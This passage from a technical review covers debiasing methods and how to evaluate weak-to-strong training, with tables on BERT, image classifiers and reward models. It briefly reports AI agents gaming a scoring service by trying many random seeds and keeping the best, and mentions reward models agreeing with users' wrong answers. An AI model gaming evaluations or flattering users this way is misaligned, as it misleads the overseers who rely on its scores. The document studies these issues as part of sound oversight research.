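Utama and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT-base, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards, and averaged most results over five runs. Besides MNLI, they used FEVER, where a model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and Quora Question Pairs, where it judges whether two questions are duplicates. Each task has at least one challenge set on which the cue misleads. For MNLI, HANS contains sentence pairs with heavy word overlap, many of which are not entailments, and MNLI-hard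 keeps the pairs that a classifier reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. For FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric makes the wording of the claim uninformative. For Quora Question Pairs, PAWS contains question pairs with nearly the same words, most of which are not duplicates.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Learned-mixin | Product-of-experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, debiased for hypothesis-only cues | 84.3% | 80.5% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
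| MNLI-hard (challenge) | 76.8% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| HANS (challenge), debiased for word overlap | 61.1% | 64.9% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| FEVER | 85.8% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 (challenge) | 57.9% | 60.4% | 61.7% | 60.5% |
| Quora, duplicates | 88.4% | 77.5% | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Quora, non-duplicates | 92.5% | 91.9% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| PAWS, duplicates (challenge) | 96.9% | 69.7% | 71.0% | 91.0% |
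| PAWS, non-duplicates (challenge) | 9.8% | 51.7% | 49.9% | 19.8% |

On MNLI and FEVER, learned-mixin and product-of-experts lost between 0.8 and 3.8 points of in-distribution accuracy and gained 2.4 to 3.8 points on the matching challenge sets. Learned-mixin lost more on MNLI than product-of-experts did, 3.8 points against 0.8, yet it gained less on MNLI-hard. Utama and colleagues could not tune learned-mixin's entropy penalty because most challenge sets come without separate data for tuning, so they kept the default. Confidence regularization lost no in-distribution accuracy on these two tasks and gained eight points on HANS. Part of that gain depended little on the bias-only model, since a main model trained on the teacher's unflattened probabilities already reached 64.4% on HANS.

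The losses were largest on Quora, mainly on duplicates. The word-overlap model classified almost 80% of the Quora training pairs correctly. It gave the true label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of all the Quora training pairs, but on only 12% of the MNLI examples. Product-of-experts therefore weakened the training signal on more than half of the Quora data. Confidence regularization kept those pairs but flattened their targets. If the teacher gives "duplicate" a probability of 95% and β is 0.9, the target falls to 57%.

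The loss probably fell mainly on duplicates because people who ask the same question tend to use the same words, so a model that stops using word overlap as evidence misses true duplicates. The same trade-off was larger on PAWS, where learned-mixin and product-of-experts raised accuracy on non-duplicates from about 10% to about 50% but lost more than 25 points on duplicates. Extra counterexamples eased the problem. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, confidence regularization reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, against 71.6% for ordinary training.

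### Where the comparison with supervisor errors breaks down

Utama and colleagues found that a product-of-experts model lost accuracy on MNLI largely on the examples that the bias-only model solves. When they added the bias-only model back at test time, accuracy returned to the level of ordinary training, but so did the poor score on HANS. An error penalty instead risks lowering accuracy on the inputs the supervisor gets wrong, which are mostly hard, as in the 1,000-input example. The BERT results therefore don't show how much accuracy an error penalty would lose on hard inputs.

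The methods also cannot simply take the weak supervisor as their bias-only model. With enough data, the combined prediction in product-of-experts matches how often each label occurs for a given input, so the main model ends up with

p(label) ∝ (frequency of the label for this input) / b(label)

In weak-to-strong training the labels are the supervisor's own predictions. If b is the supervisor, the numerator and denominator are equal for every label, so the best student gives all labels the same probability. Confidence regularization has the same problem, because a supervisor that gives nearly full probability to its own labels makes β close to 1 everywhere and flattens every target. Debiasing worked for BERT because the training labels were true, so some of them differed from the bias-only model's predictions, which can't happen when the bias-only model is the supervisor that produced the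 labels.

A developer who suspects a specific cue, such as prompt length, can still train a bias-only model on that cue alone. But the errors in weak labels then change which inputs product-of-experts damages. Suppose the weak label is "yes" for 70% of the prompts that carry the cue, and take two such prompts whose true answer is "yes". On an easy one, the supervisor would say "yes" 95% of the time, and on a hard one 60% of the time. Dividing by b gives

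- easy prompt: 0.95/0.7 against 0.05/0.3, so the student gives "yes" 89%
- hard prompt: 0.60/0.7 against 0.40/0.3, so the student gives "yes" 39%

The student now gets the hard prompt wrong, although the prompt's weak label was right more often than wrong. With true labels, the division could not have changed the answer. So when labels on hard inputs can be wrong, the loss falls on the hard examples that the cue solves, rather than on all the examples it solves. Confidence regularization would give the student an average target of about 55% "yes" on the hard prompt, which is uncertain but still right, as long as the teacher has learned the 60% correctly.

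Two findings do carry over from BERT to students. First, the size of the loss depended on how much of the training data the cue could explain, so a developer can check for this overlap before training. Second, average accuracy did not show which inputs the loss fell on. Product-of-experts lost 7.6 points on Quora duplicates but gained a point on non-duplicates.

A penalty on a student's stated confidence pushes that confidence towards the same value on every input, whereas confidence regularization lowers it only on inputs where the cue predicts the label. On MNLI, confidence regularization improved calibration, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.0 to 5.4 points.

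### When hard or mislabelled examples look like counterexamples

Developers often do not know which cue a model has picked up. Several image classification methods therefore use a model's behaviour during training to try to find the examples that contradict the cue, called bias-conflicting examples. These methods are closer to an error penalty because they use a weak model's failures as information.

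Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, describe the widely used version called Learning from Failure. It trains a biased model B with a loss that favours examples B already predicts well, so that B comes to rely on whatever is easiest to learn. A second model D trains on the same data, with each example weighted by

w = (loss of B) / (loss of B + loss of D)

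If D gives the label a probability of 0.5, the weight is 0.13 when B gives it 0.9 and 0.77 when B gives it 0.1. The example with the higher weight might be a bias-conflicting one, such as a frog on a beach when most training photos show frogs in swamps, but it might also be a blurred photo of a frog in a swamp or a clear photo with the wrong label. With the same probabilities from B and D, all three get the same weight. Lee and colleagues improve B by first removing the examples on which several quickly trained models give the label a low probability, but this rule doesn't distinguish the three cases either.

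Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, tested debiasing methods on data with no misleading cue. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour, and made a version with random colours, on which every method should have done as well as ordinary training. Ordinary training reached 97.8% accuracy, Learning from Failure 95.1% and their own method 96.8%. They attribute the loss to hard digits, which their method mistakes for bias-conflicting ones and then emphasises. They did not break the errors down by difficulty, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

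One earlier debiasing method guesses which examples are bias-conflicting by scoring them with two biased models that train only on examples they are confident about. This is more careful than relying on a single loss. On Colored MNIST, more than 99% of the examples it flagged were bias-conflicting. On celebrity photos, the figure was 79%, and the method found only half of the bias-conflicting photos. Guesses about realistic data are likely to be at least as rough as these.

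These methods go from helping to hurting when the cue is weak. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, varied the share of bias-conflicting images in Colored MNIST and tested on images whose colours carried no information.

| Bias-conflicting share of training images | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | DisEnt | SiH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 90.9% | 85.2% |
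| 10% | 91.2% | 82.0% | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| 2% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| 0.5% | 43.7% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.6% |

DisEnt extends Learning from Failure by swapping features between images, and SiH, Vandenhirtz and colleagues' own method, weights each example by how badly the biased model predicts it. All three methods helped a great deal when there were almost no counterexamples. With 20% counterexamples, all three did worse than no debiasing, and Learning from Failure lost almost 25 points. Vandenhirtz and colleagues think the cue is then no longer easier to learn than the shape of the digit, so the biased model's failures no longer help identify the cue. A developer would have the same problem with a weak supervisor whose errors have little to do with any simple cue.

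Wrong labels make it even harder to identify bias-conflicting examples by their loss. In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) tested debiasing methods on a version of Colored MNIST with 54,000 training images, of which 1% (roughly 540) were bias-conflicting. They replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, which left about 4,900 images mislabelled. A method that emphasises high-loss examples therefore gives most of the extra weight to wrong labels. Learning from Failure scored 29.9%, against 39.2% for ordinary training. One of the four debiasing methods, which gives more weight to the examples that a first model got wrong, did better than ordinary training, with 63.2%. On a second dataset of photos with blur and other corruptions, all four did worse than ordinary training.

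Methods built to remove wrong labels removed nearly all of the mislabelled images, but also many of the bias-conflicting ones, which were hard to learn too. Six of the seven such methods that Ahn and Yun tried scored below ordinary training. Anyone who filters weak labels faces the same problem, because correctly labelled hard inputs can be mistaken for mislabelled ones.

Ahn and Yun's remedy is to ignore the label when looking for the cue. They train a biased model on examples that are probably clean and bias-aligned, then compute the entropy of its prediction for every image:

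H(x) = −(sum over classes c of p(c) log p(c))

When an image's colour fits its true digit, the biased model makes a confident, low-entropy prediction even if the label is wrong. It makes less confident predictions, with higher entropy, on bias-conflicting images. Sampling images in proportion to their entropy before applying a method for wrong labels raised accuracy on Colored MNIST to 91.8%. The gain was eight points on photos of people performing actions, four on portraits, and less than one on corrupted photos.

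The random labels in this experiment fell equally often on easy and hard images, so the remedy was not tested on the most difficult case. Weak supervisors err mainly on hard inputs, and a biased model is also unsure of those. Sampling by entropy would then fill the training data with the inputs most often mislabeled. If a supervisor gets nine in ten of the hardest mathematics problems wrong, no later filter could rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones on those problems.

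### What debiasing costs in recent language and reward models

The loss still occurs in models from 2025 and 2026, though it often doesn't show in average accuracy. The clearest measurements come from reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that developers can train the chatbot to score higher. These models often give longer replies higher scores, because the people who compared replies for the training data tended to prefer longer ones.

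Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, removed a reward model's length bias with a design much like an error penalty. They trained a small second model to predict the reward from the length of the reply alone, and penalized the reward model for any correlation between its scores and these predictions. They alternated between training the two models, then tested the reward model on pairs of replies for which people had marked the better one.

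| Reward model and test pairs | Ordinary training | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, better reply is longer | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, better reply is shorter | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, all pairs | 66.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemma2-9B, better reply is longer | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemma2-9B, better reply is shorter | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than a point, but accuracy on pairs where the better reply was longer fell by 7 and 12 points. As with BERT, accuracy fell on the examples that the cue solves. Zhao, Cai and colleagues argue that the model did not lose ability, since a model that ranked replies purely by length would score 100% on those pairs without understanding any of them. Results from chatbots support this argument. After correction for length, those trained with the debiased Qwen model's judgements had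 a win rate of 62.2% against a reference model, compared with 58.6% for those trained with the ordinary reward model. But the researchers also grant that people may prefer some long replies because they are more thorough. If so, part of the 7 to 12 point drop is a real loss, and the accuracy figures cannot show how much.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found the same exchange with two older corrections, which adjust the scores of an already trained reward model. They used the RM-Bench test, where "easy" and "hard" refer to style, not to difficulty as defined here. On the easy part the better reply also has the more impressive format, and on the hard part the worse reply does. One correction estimates how much of each score comes from length and subtracts it. Applied to a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered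 accuracy on the easy part from 88.4% to 59.6% and raised it on the hard part from 49.8% to 80.1%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so neither change would be visible from that figure alone.

Their own method avoids this trade-off, but mainly because it changes the reward model's behaviour less. It finds the neurons that best track five features of style, including length and bold text, and fixes their activity at its median values. The same reward model then scored 89.0% on the easy part and 49.0% on the hard part, so it kept its accuracy and almost all of its bias. The method looked better when such scores were used to train chatbots. With a smaller, 2-billion-parameter reward model, a plain length penalty cut a chatbot's win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%, while the neuron method raised it to 50.1%. After correction for length, however, the penalty gave the higher win rate, 44.5% against 41.9%.

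The strength of the correction matters as much as its type. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a debiasing term to the training loss, with a weight λ. At 0.1 the term had too little effect on length bias. At 1 it greatly reduced the bias and gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. At 10 it removed the bias but significantly lowered accuracy, so choosing λ by the bias measure alone would have given the lowest accuracy of the three.

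Some recent studies report almost no loss, usually under conditions that make a loss hard to see. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) tested instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on MNLI, FEVER and Quora again, and on a dataset of toxic comments. They split the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into components and discarded the smaller ones. This closed between 23% and 68% of the accuracy gap between examples that fit the cue and those that do not, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. But they used the two-point limit to choose how much to discard, and they measured accuracy on test sets that balance the two groups. Removing a cue tends to help on such test sets, whereas the BERT losses appeared on ordinary test data, where the cue usually helps.

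*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) removes a different kind of unwanted trait. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method removed all the harmful answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. Insecure code and bad general advice need few of the same features, so there is little entanglement between them. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, even report gains on both ordinary and shifted test data for 3-billion-parameter models that learned causal and logical reasoning. However, they fine-tuned on only 100 examples, and ordinary fine-tuning on so little data leaves plenty of room for improvement.

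The best guide to when the loss will be large is Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, who tried the same simple removal on several biases in five reward models. For each bias they found a direction in the model's last layer, as the difference between the average features of examples with and without the trait. They then subtracted the part of each feature vector h that lies along that direction d, which has length 1:

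new h = h − α (d · h) d

Removing length bias completely (α = 1) lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer version of the test, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The accompanying statistical test rules out only losses of five points or more. The removal worked on biases in both directions. An old model preferred long answers, while several newer ones preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones because their developers had already trained them against verbosity.

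Agreement with the user was harder to separate from correctness. Depending on the model, a user's suggestion of a wrong answer made the model prefer that answer in 24% to 63% of the cases where it would otherwise have chosen correctly. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this, but also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other losses. Fein and colleagues conclude that the features for agreement and for correctness lie along the same direction. An adversary that finds difficulty in a student's features has the same problem.

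Confidence is a closer case, since it carries much of the same information as difficulty. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the statement a reward model preferred and whether the model could tell which answer was right. In one Qwen-based model the correlation was only 0.18, and removing the confidence directions raised it to 0.39, because they mostly encoded a general preference for sounding sure. In two Llama-based models the correlation started at 0.35 and 0.27. Full removal cut it to 0.13 and 0.10, while removing half of each direction gave 0.35 and 0.33. A student whose features already track difficulty well is in the position of the Llama-based models, where full removal destroyed most of the useful signal but removing half did no harm.

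## Measuring the overlap before training and the loss afterwards

Before training a student with an error penalty, a developer can measure how closely the supervisor's errors follow difficulty. This requires a difficulty score for each input and a few hundred trusted labels. After training, the developer needs more trusted labels to find out whether the student copied the supervisor's errors or lost its ability on hard inputs. These two failures can produce the same average accuracy but require opposite changes to the penalty.

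### Choosing a difficulty measure

The difficulty score must not use the supervisor's own mistakes. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reviews the options. Published ratings, such as the levels in MATH, are costly to collect and mostly reflect what people find hard. A common alternative is item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the solvers together, from a record of who solved what. In its simplest version,

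probability that a solver of ability a answers a question of difficulty b = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Because the method estimates both numbers, a question does not count as hard merely because weak solvers attempted it.

If the supervisor is a model, human difficulty ratings may predict its errors poorly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used about 4,000 mathematics competition problems with both school students' results and several models' success rates. Linear probes on a model's internal features, recorded before it began to answer, predicted human difficulty well (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) and the model's own success rate less well (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. Human ratings alone could therefore understate how closely a model supervisor's errors follow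 what is hard for models.

The error rates of other models have a different flaw, since those models may share the supervisor's mistakes for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 130 language models on two benchmarks. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them, and the similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions. If the same cue misleads both the reference models and the supervisor, every input with that cue will look hard. It is safer to use both a human rating and the average error rate of several models from other developers, and to check whether the supervisor's errors rise with each. Averaging also reduces noise. With five attempts by one model, a success rate of 50% is uncertain by about 44 percentage points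 either way, compared with about 14 for fifty attempts.

### How many trusted labels each group needs

Next, the developer sorts the inputs into difficulty groups, draws the same number at random from each group, and obtains correct labels for them. The supervisor's error rate in a group is the share of these inputs that it mislabelled. If the rate is p and the group has n trusted labels, the 95% margin of error is roughly

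margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Trusted labels in the group | Margin if the error rate is 40% | Margin if the error rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 9.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 200 | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 800 | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |

With 200 labels per group, a 40% error rate can be estimated to within about 7 points and a 5% rate to within about 3. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, but fewer than 200 are enough to detect strong entanglement. In the invented example with 1,000 inputs, the supervisor mislabels 5% of the easy inputs and 40% of the hard ones. With 50 labels per group, the estimated range for that 35-point difference would be about 20 to 50 points.

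The formula is unreliable for rates near zero. With 50 labels and a 5% rate, the margin is larger than the rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by computing each interval on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converting the endpoints back to rates. This gives an interval of 2.7% to 9.0% for 10 errors in 200 labels, and 0.7% to 28% for one error in 20.

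The developer should also estimate the error rate for each class within each group, because errors concentrated in one class make even a linear penalty harmful. The classes may be very unequal in size. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add one right and one wrong label to each class before calculating. With this adjustment, the 12-billion-parameter model in *FinVeriQA*, which missed five of eight requests for advice, has an estimated error rate of 60%, with an interval from about 30% to 90%. The interval is so wide that the developer can conclude little more than that the rate is high.

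Lee, Zeng and colleagues also suggest labelling about ten examples of each class first, then using the remaining labels where they narrow the interval most. This helps with rare classes but makes little difference for difficulty groups. In the invented example, the best split of 400 labels (277 hard and 123 easy) reduces the margin on the difference between the two error rates from 7.4 points to 6.9.

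### Comparing difficulty with the student's features

An error penalty acts on whatever information its adversary can find in the student. The developer can look for this information in advance by training two small classifiers on the trusted labels to predict whether a weak label is wrong. One receives only the difficulty score, and the other receives the student's internal features. The developer should test both on held-out inputs.

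A convenient score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled input ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Chance gives 0.5. In the invented example, 89% of the mislabelled inputs are hard, compared with 39% of the correctly labelled ones, so difficulty alone gives

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.89 − 0.39) / 2 = 0.75

A classifier that reaches 0.75 from the student's features may therefore have learned only difficulty. The simplest way to check is to compute its AUROC separately for hard and easy inputs. If it has learned only difficulty, it will score about 0.5 in both groups. With 200 hard inputs, 80 of them mislabelled, a score must exceed about 0.58 to be unlikely to arise by chance. With only 10 errors among 200 easy inputs, the threshold rises to about 0.68, so a test within the easy group will detect only strong patterns.

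The comparison should also include simple baselines, such as question length. On three mathematics benchmarks, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model would answer correctly. A linear probe on the model's features had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for a classifier that used only word frequencies and 0.61 for question length. For a general model of the same size, however, question length had an AUROC of 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68.

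Those probes predicted a model's own failures, and a student's features may be less useful for predicting the failures of a different model. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), probe predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty ratings of competition problems, but only 0.58 with ratings derived from other models' attempts at school problems. Noise in the second set of ratings may explain part of this gap. If the pattern holds for students and supervisors, an adversary will detect general difficulty more easily than the supervisor's particular weaknesses.

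A student has thousands of features and the developer only a few hundred trusted labels, so a classifier can easily fit noise. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), which predicts the difficulty of planning problems from hidden states, has three useful controls:

- Hold out all the problems of one task at a time, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising the task.
- Remove the part of the hidden states that simple properties of the problem predict linearly, then train on what remains.
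- Shuffle the targets and train again. Any success on shuffled targets is a sign of a flaw in the procedure.

For supervisor errors, the second control would remove the part that difficulty predicts. But removing that part linearly would miss the signed feature from the invented example, just as a linear penalty does. Computing separate scores within each group avoids this problem.

If nothing predicts the errors, they are random and a penalty can do little. If the features predict errors no better than difficulty does, a plain error penalty can only remove difficulty, and the developer should not use one. If the features do better within a group, the supervisor makes some other predictable kind of error, and a penalty aimed at it may help. The same classifier can also pick out weak labels that are probably right, which is how Uzunoğlu and colleagues use theirs.

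### Why unlabelled data cannot replace trusted labels

Trusted labels are expensive, while unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful. But Li and Cai prove, again for the simple case of a linear student, that a developer with several supervisors cannot in general work out the supervisors' errors from where they disagree on unlabelled inputs.

Even knowing the size of the supervisors' errors would not be enough to predict the student's error. In Li and Cai's example with an average squared error of 5, the supervisors' error has parts of size 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with true labels. The student's final error is therefore 3 if its features can express only the small part, and 6 if they can express only the large one.

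In their second example, each input has three independent properties, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Supervisor 1 gives the label 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The truth is either ½u + v or −½u − v. These cannot be distinguished with any amount of unlabelled data, because the inputs, the weak labels and the trained students are the same in both cases. The squared error of any prediction is the sum of the squared coefficients that remain after subtracting the truth.

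| Squared error | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best mix of supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Under the first truth, training a student on supervisor 1 makes the result worse by 1, and under the second it improves the result by 3. The best mix of the two supervisors also reverses between the two truths. Any rule that decides without true labels whether training will help must be wrong at least half the time under one of the truths.

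This is because disagreement between supervisors reveals only how their errors differ. If every supervisor makes the same mistake, their labels look exactly as they would if the mistaken answer were correct. This holds for any kind of student, not just a linear one. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry because Goel and colleagues found that capable models make similar errors.

The number of trusted labels required depends on how many choices are open, not on the size of the student. In Li and Cai's simulations, when all the options involved the same question, about 100 to 110 labels were enough to judge correctly, nine times out of ten, whether training would help. When the questions were independent, the number needed rose from 175 for two options to 749 for 256. These experiments were synthetic, so the numbers are only a rough guide for fine-tuned language models.

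Li and Cai also show that randomly drawn labels can miss rare kinds of input. A kind that makes up 1% of the data will be absent from 200 random labels about 13% of the time. If hard inputs are rare, sampling from each difficulty group is much safer than sampling from the whole dataset.

### Accuracy in four cells

After training, the developer should test the student on new trusted labels and report its accuracy on easy and hard inputs, splitting each group by whether the supervisor was right or wrong. The table reports these accuracies for four students on the 1,000 inputs in the invented example.

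| Student | Easy, supervisor right (475) | Easy, supervisor wrong (25) | Hard, supervisor right (300) | Hard, supervisor wrong (200) | Overall accuracy | Agreement with weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect student | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Student with its features | 98% | 98% | 90% | 90% | 94% | 75.6% |
| Student that lost its features | 98% | 98% | 60% | 60% | 79% | 72.6% |
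| Imitator | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |

The imitator and the student that lost its features are both 60% accurate on the 500 hard inputs. The imitator gets all 300 inputs right where the supervisor was right and none of the 200 where the supervisor was wrong. The other student gets 180 of the 300 and 120 of the 200. The imitator may need a stronger penalty, while the other student needs a weaker one or none, so a developer who saw only the 60% would have to guess which way to adjust the penalty.

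Real students will fall between these extremes, and a difference between the two hard cells does not always come from imitation. Hard inputs vary in difficulty, and the supervisor probably errs on the hardest of them, where the student would do worse anyway. A copy of the student trained on true labels gives a reference, because it cannot have learned the supervisor's mistakes from its labels. If the copy scores 92% and 84% in the two hard cells and the student scores 85% and 77%, both have an 8-point difference. The student then shows no sign of imitation, although it scores 7 points lower than the copy in both cells.

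Researchers have already used simpler versions of this table. Burns and colleagues split the student's agreement with its supervisor by whether the supervisor was right. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though training pushed all of them to copy. Goel and colleagues divided test inputs by whether the supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels were each right, across 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models. On inputs where only the supervisor was wrong, students trained on weak labels were right 71.9% of the time. Neither study split these results by difficulty, so neither shows whether the students' remaining errors were on hard inputs.

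The cell for hard inputs that the supervisor got wrong matters most, but only about 80 of every 200 trusted labels on hard inputs fall in it. With 80 inputs, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The developer needs 500 trusted labels on hard inputs to get 200 in that cell. The cell for easy inputs that the supervisor got wrong would get only about 10 of every 200 labels on easy inputs, too few to report a percentage.

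The trusted test set should also contain a similar mix of true answers at each level of difficulty. Otherwise a student could do well on hard inputs by recognising that they are hard and giving the most common answer among them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project at Anthropic, by balancing "true" and "false" labels at every difficulty level in a test of whether programs are correct.

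### Why weak labels are a misleading test set

A developer with few trusted labels might test the student on weak labels that it did not train on. In the table, this test would rank the imitator first with 100% agreement, although it is the least accurate of the four. The perfect student would agree with only 77.5% of the labels.

Theory offers some support for testing on imperfect labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) concludes that a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the best possible classifier can be the same for noisy labels as for clean ones, even when the error rate varies from input to input. For yes-or-no labels, this requires that each input's label be more likely right than wrong. A supervisor that always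 follows a cue breaks this condition on every input where the cue is misleading. A supervisor that gets nine in ten of the hardest problems wrong would also break it.

Even when the condition holds, it ensures only that the best possible classifier agrees most with the weak labels. Among imperfect students, a less accurate one can still agree with them more. If the supervisor mislabels a share p of a group at random, each extra point of true accuracy in that group adds 1 − 2p points of agreement. That is 0.9 for the easy inputs and 0.2 for the hard ones, so a point gained on easy inputs counts 4.5 times as much. If one student is 20 points better than another on hard inputs and 5 points worse on easy ones, its true accuracy is 7.5 points higher overall, but its agreement with the weak labels is slightly lower.

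Using noisy labels to choose a model or decide when to stop training can greatly reduce performance in practice. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) compares the best model according to noisy labels with the truly best model in 18 collections of models. The model chosen by noisy labels was less accurate in every collection, by 1 to 16 points. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, using weak labels instead of true labels to decide when to stop training recovered about 10 points less of the performance gap.

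A developer could try to correct the agreement for the supervisor's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a standard formula for a model that judges answers as right or wrong:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Both are 60% if weak labels serve as the judge on the hard inputs and the student's mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. The student with its features agrees with 58% of the weak labels on those inputs, and the formula correctly gives its accuracy as (0.58 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.2 = 90%.

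The formula fails when the student copies the supervisor's mistakes, which is the case that matters most. For an imitator, which agrees with every weak label, it gives an accuracy of 300%. That is obviously wrong, but a student that copies only some of the mistakes could get a believable score that is far too high. The result is also very sensitive to the supervisor's error rate. With 200 trusted labels, the supervisor's accuracy on hard inputs could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%, which would put the student's corrected accuracy between 74% and an impossible 183%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when few true labels are available. Scoring the student directly on the same 200 labels would give its accuracy on hard inputs to within about 4 points.

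A limited budget for correct labels should therefore go to the test set before the training set. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) also considers relabelling the evaluation set to get an unbiased ranking of models.

### Choosing λ

Choosing the penalty weight, λ, requires trusted labels, as does any choice between models. The developer should train one student without the penalty and others at several values of λ, then compare their accuracy on hard inputs. Accuracy in the cell where the supervisor was wrong is not a suitable target by itself, because on yes-or-no questions a student that always contradicts the supervisor would score 100% there.

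The cells help explain a change. If accuracy rises where the supervisor was wrong and stays level where it was right, the penalty is reducing imitation. If accuracy falls in both hard cells, the penalty is probably removing features the student needs, and λ is too high. Both can happen at once as λ increases, so the best λ may be well below the value that makes the adversary fail.

Small differences between values of λ are hard to detect. Suppose two students give different results on 30 of 200 hard inputs, with one right on 20 of these and the other on 10. Their accuracy differs by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the difference could still be chance. If the developer can't tell several values apart, the smallest is the safest choice because it does the least damage to the features.

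Trying many values also inflates the best score. If ten students each have a true accuracy of 90% on hard inputs, the best score among them on 200 labels could be about 3 points too high by luck alone. Wen and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when they had AI agents search for better ways to train a student and allowed unlimited submissions to a scoring service. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept those that scored best. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of search. Trusted labels used to choose λ should therefore be separate from those used for the final report, and the adversary's training labels should be separate from both.

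If true labels are available for a whole dataset, as in a research experiment, the report can also include how much worse the results are when settings are chosen without them. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) does this for the choice of when to stop training. It reports the best test accuracy reached during training, the average test accuracy over the last few passes through the data, and the test accuracy at the stopping point selected using noisy validation labels. The same comparison can be made for λ.

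### Comparing with the strong ceiling

The performance gap recovered (PGR) can hide where the student lost accuracy. The student that lost its features has a PGR of 9% on the whole invented dataset. Its PGR is 100% on easy inputs, where it matches the 98% ceiling, and 0% on hard inputs, where it only matches the supervisor's 60%. Reporting the PGR for each difficulty group shows that the loss is on hard inputs. On easy inputs, however, the supervisor is only 3 points below the ceiling, so small errors in any of the three accuracies can change the PGR greatly. The accuracies should therefore appear beside it.

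Despite its name, the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit. Goel and colleagues found that students trained on weak labels were right on 42.2% of the inputs where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong. They attribute this to knowledge that the students gained from the supervisor, although some of these inputs may simply be close calls on which any two training runs would differ. The choice of ceiling affects the result considerably:

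| Average over 15 tasks and 12 pairs of models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
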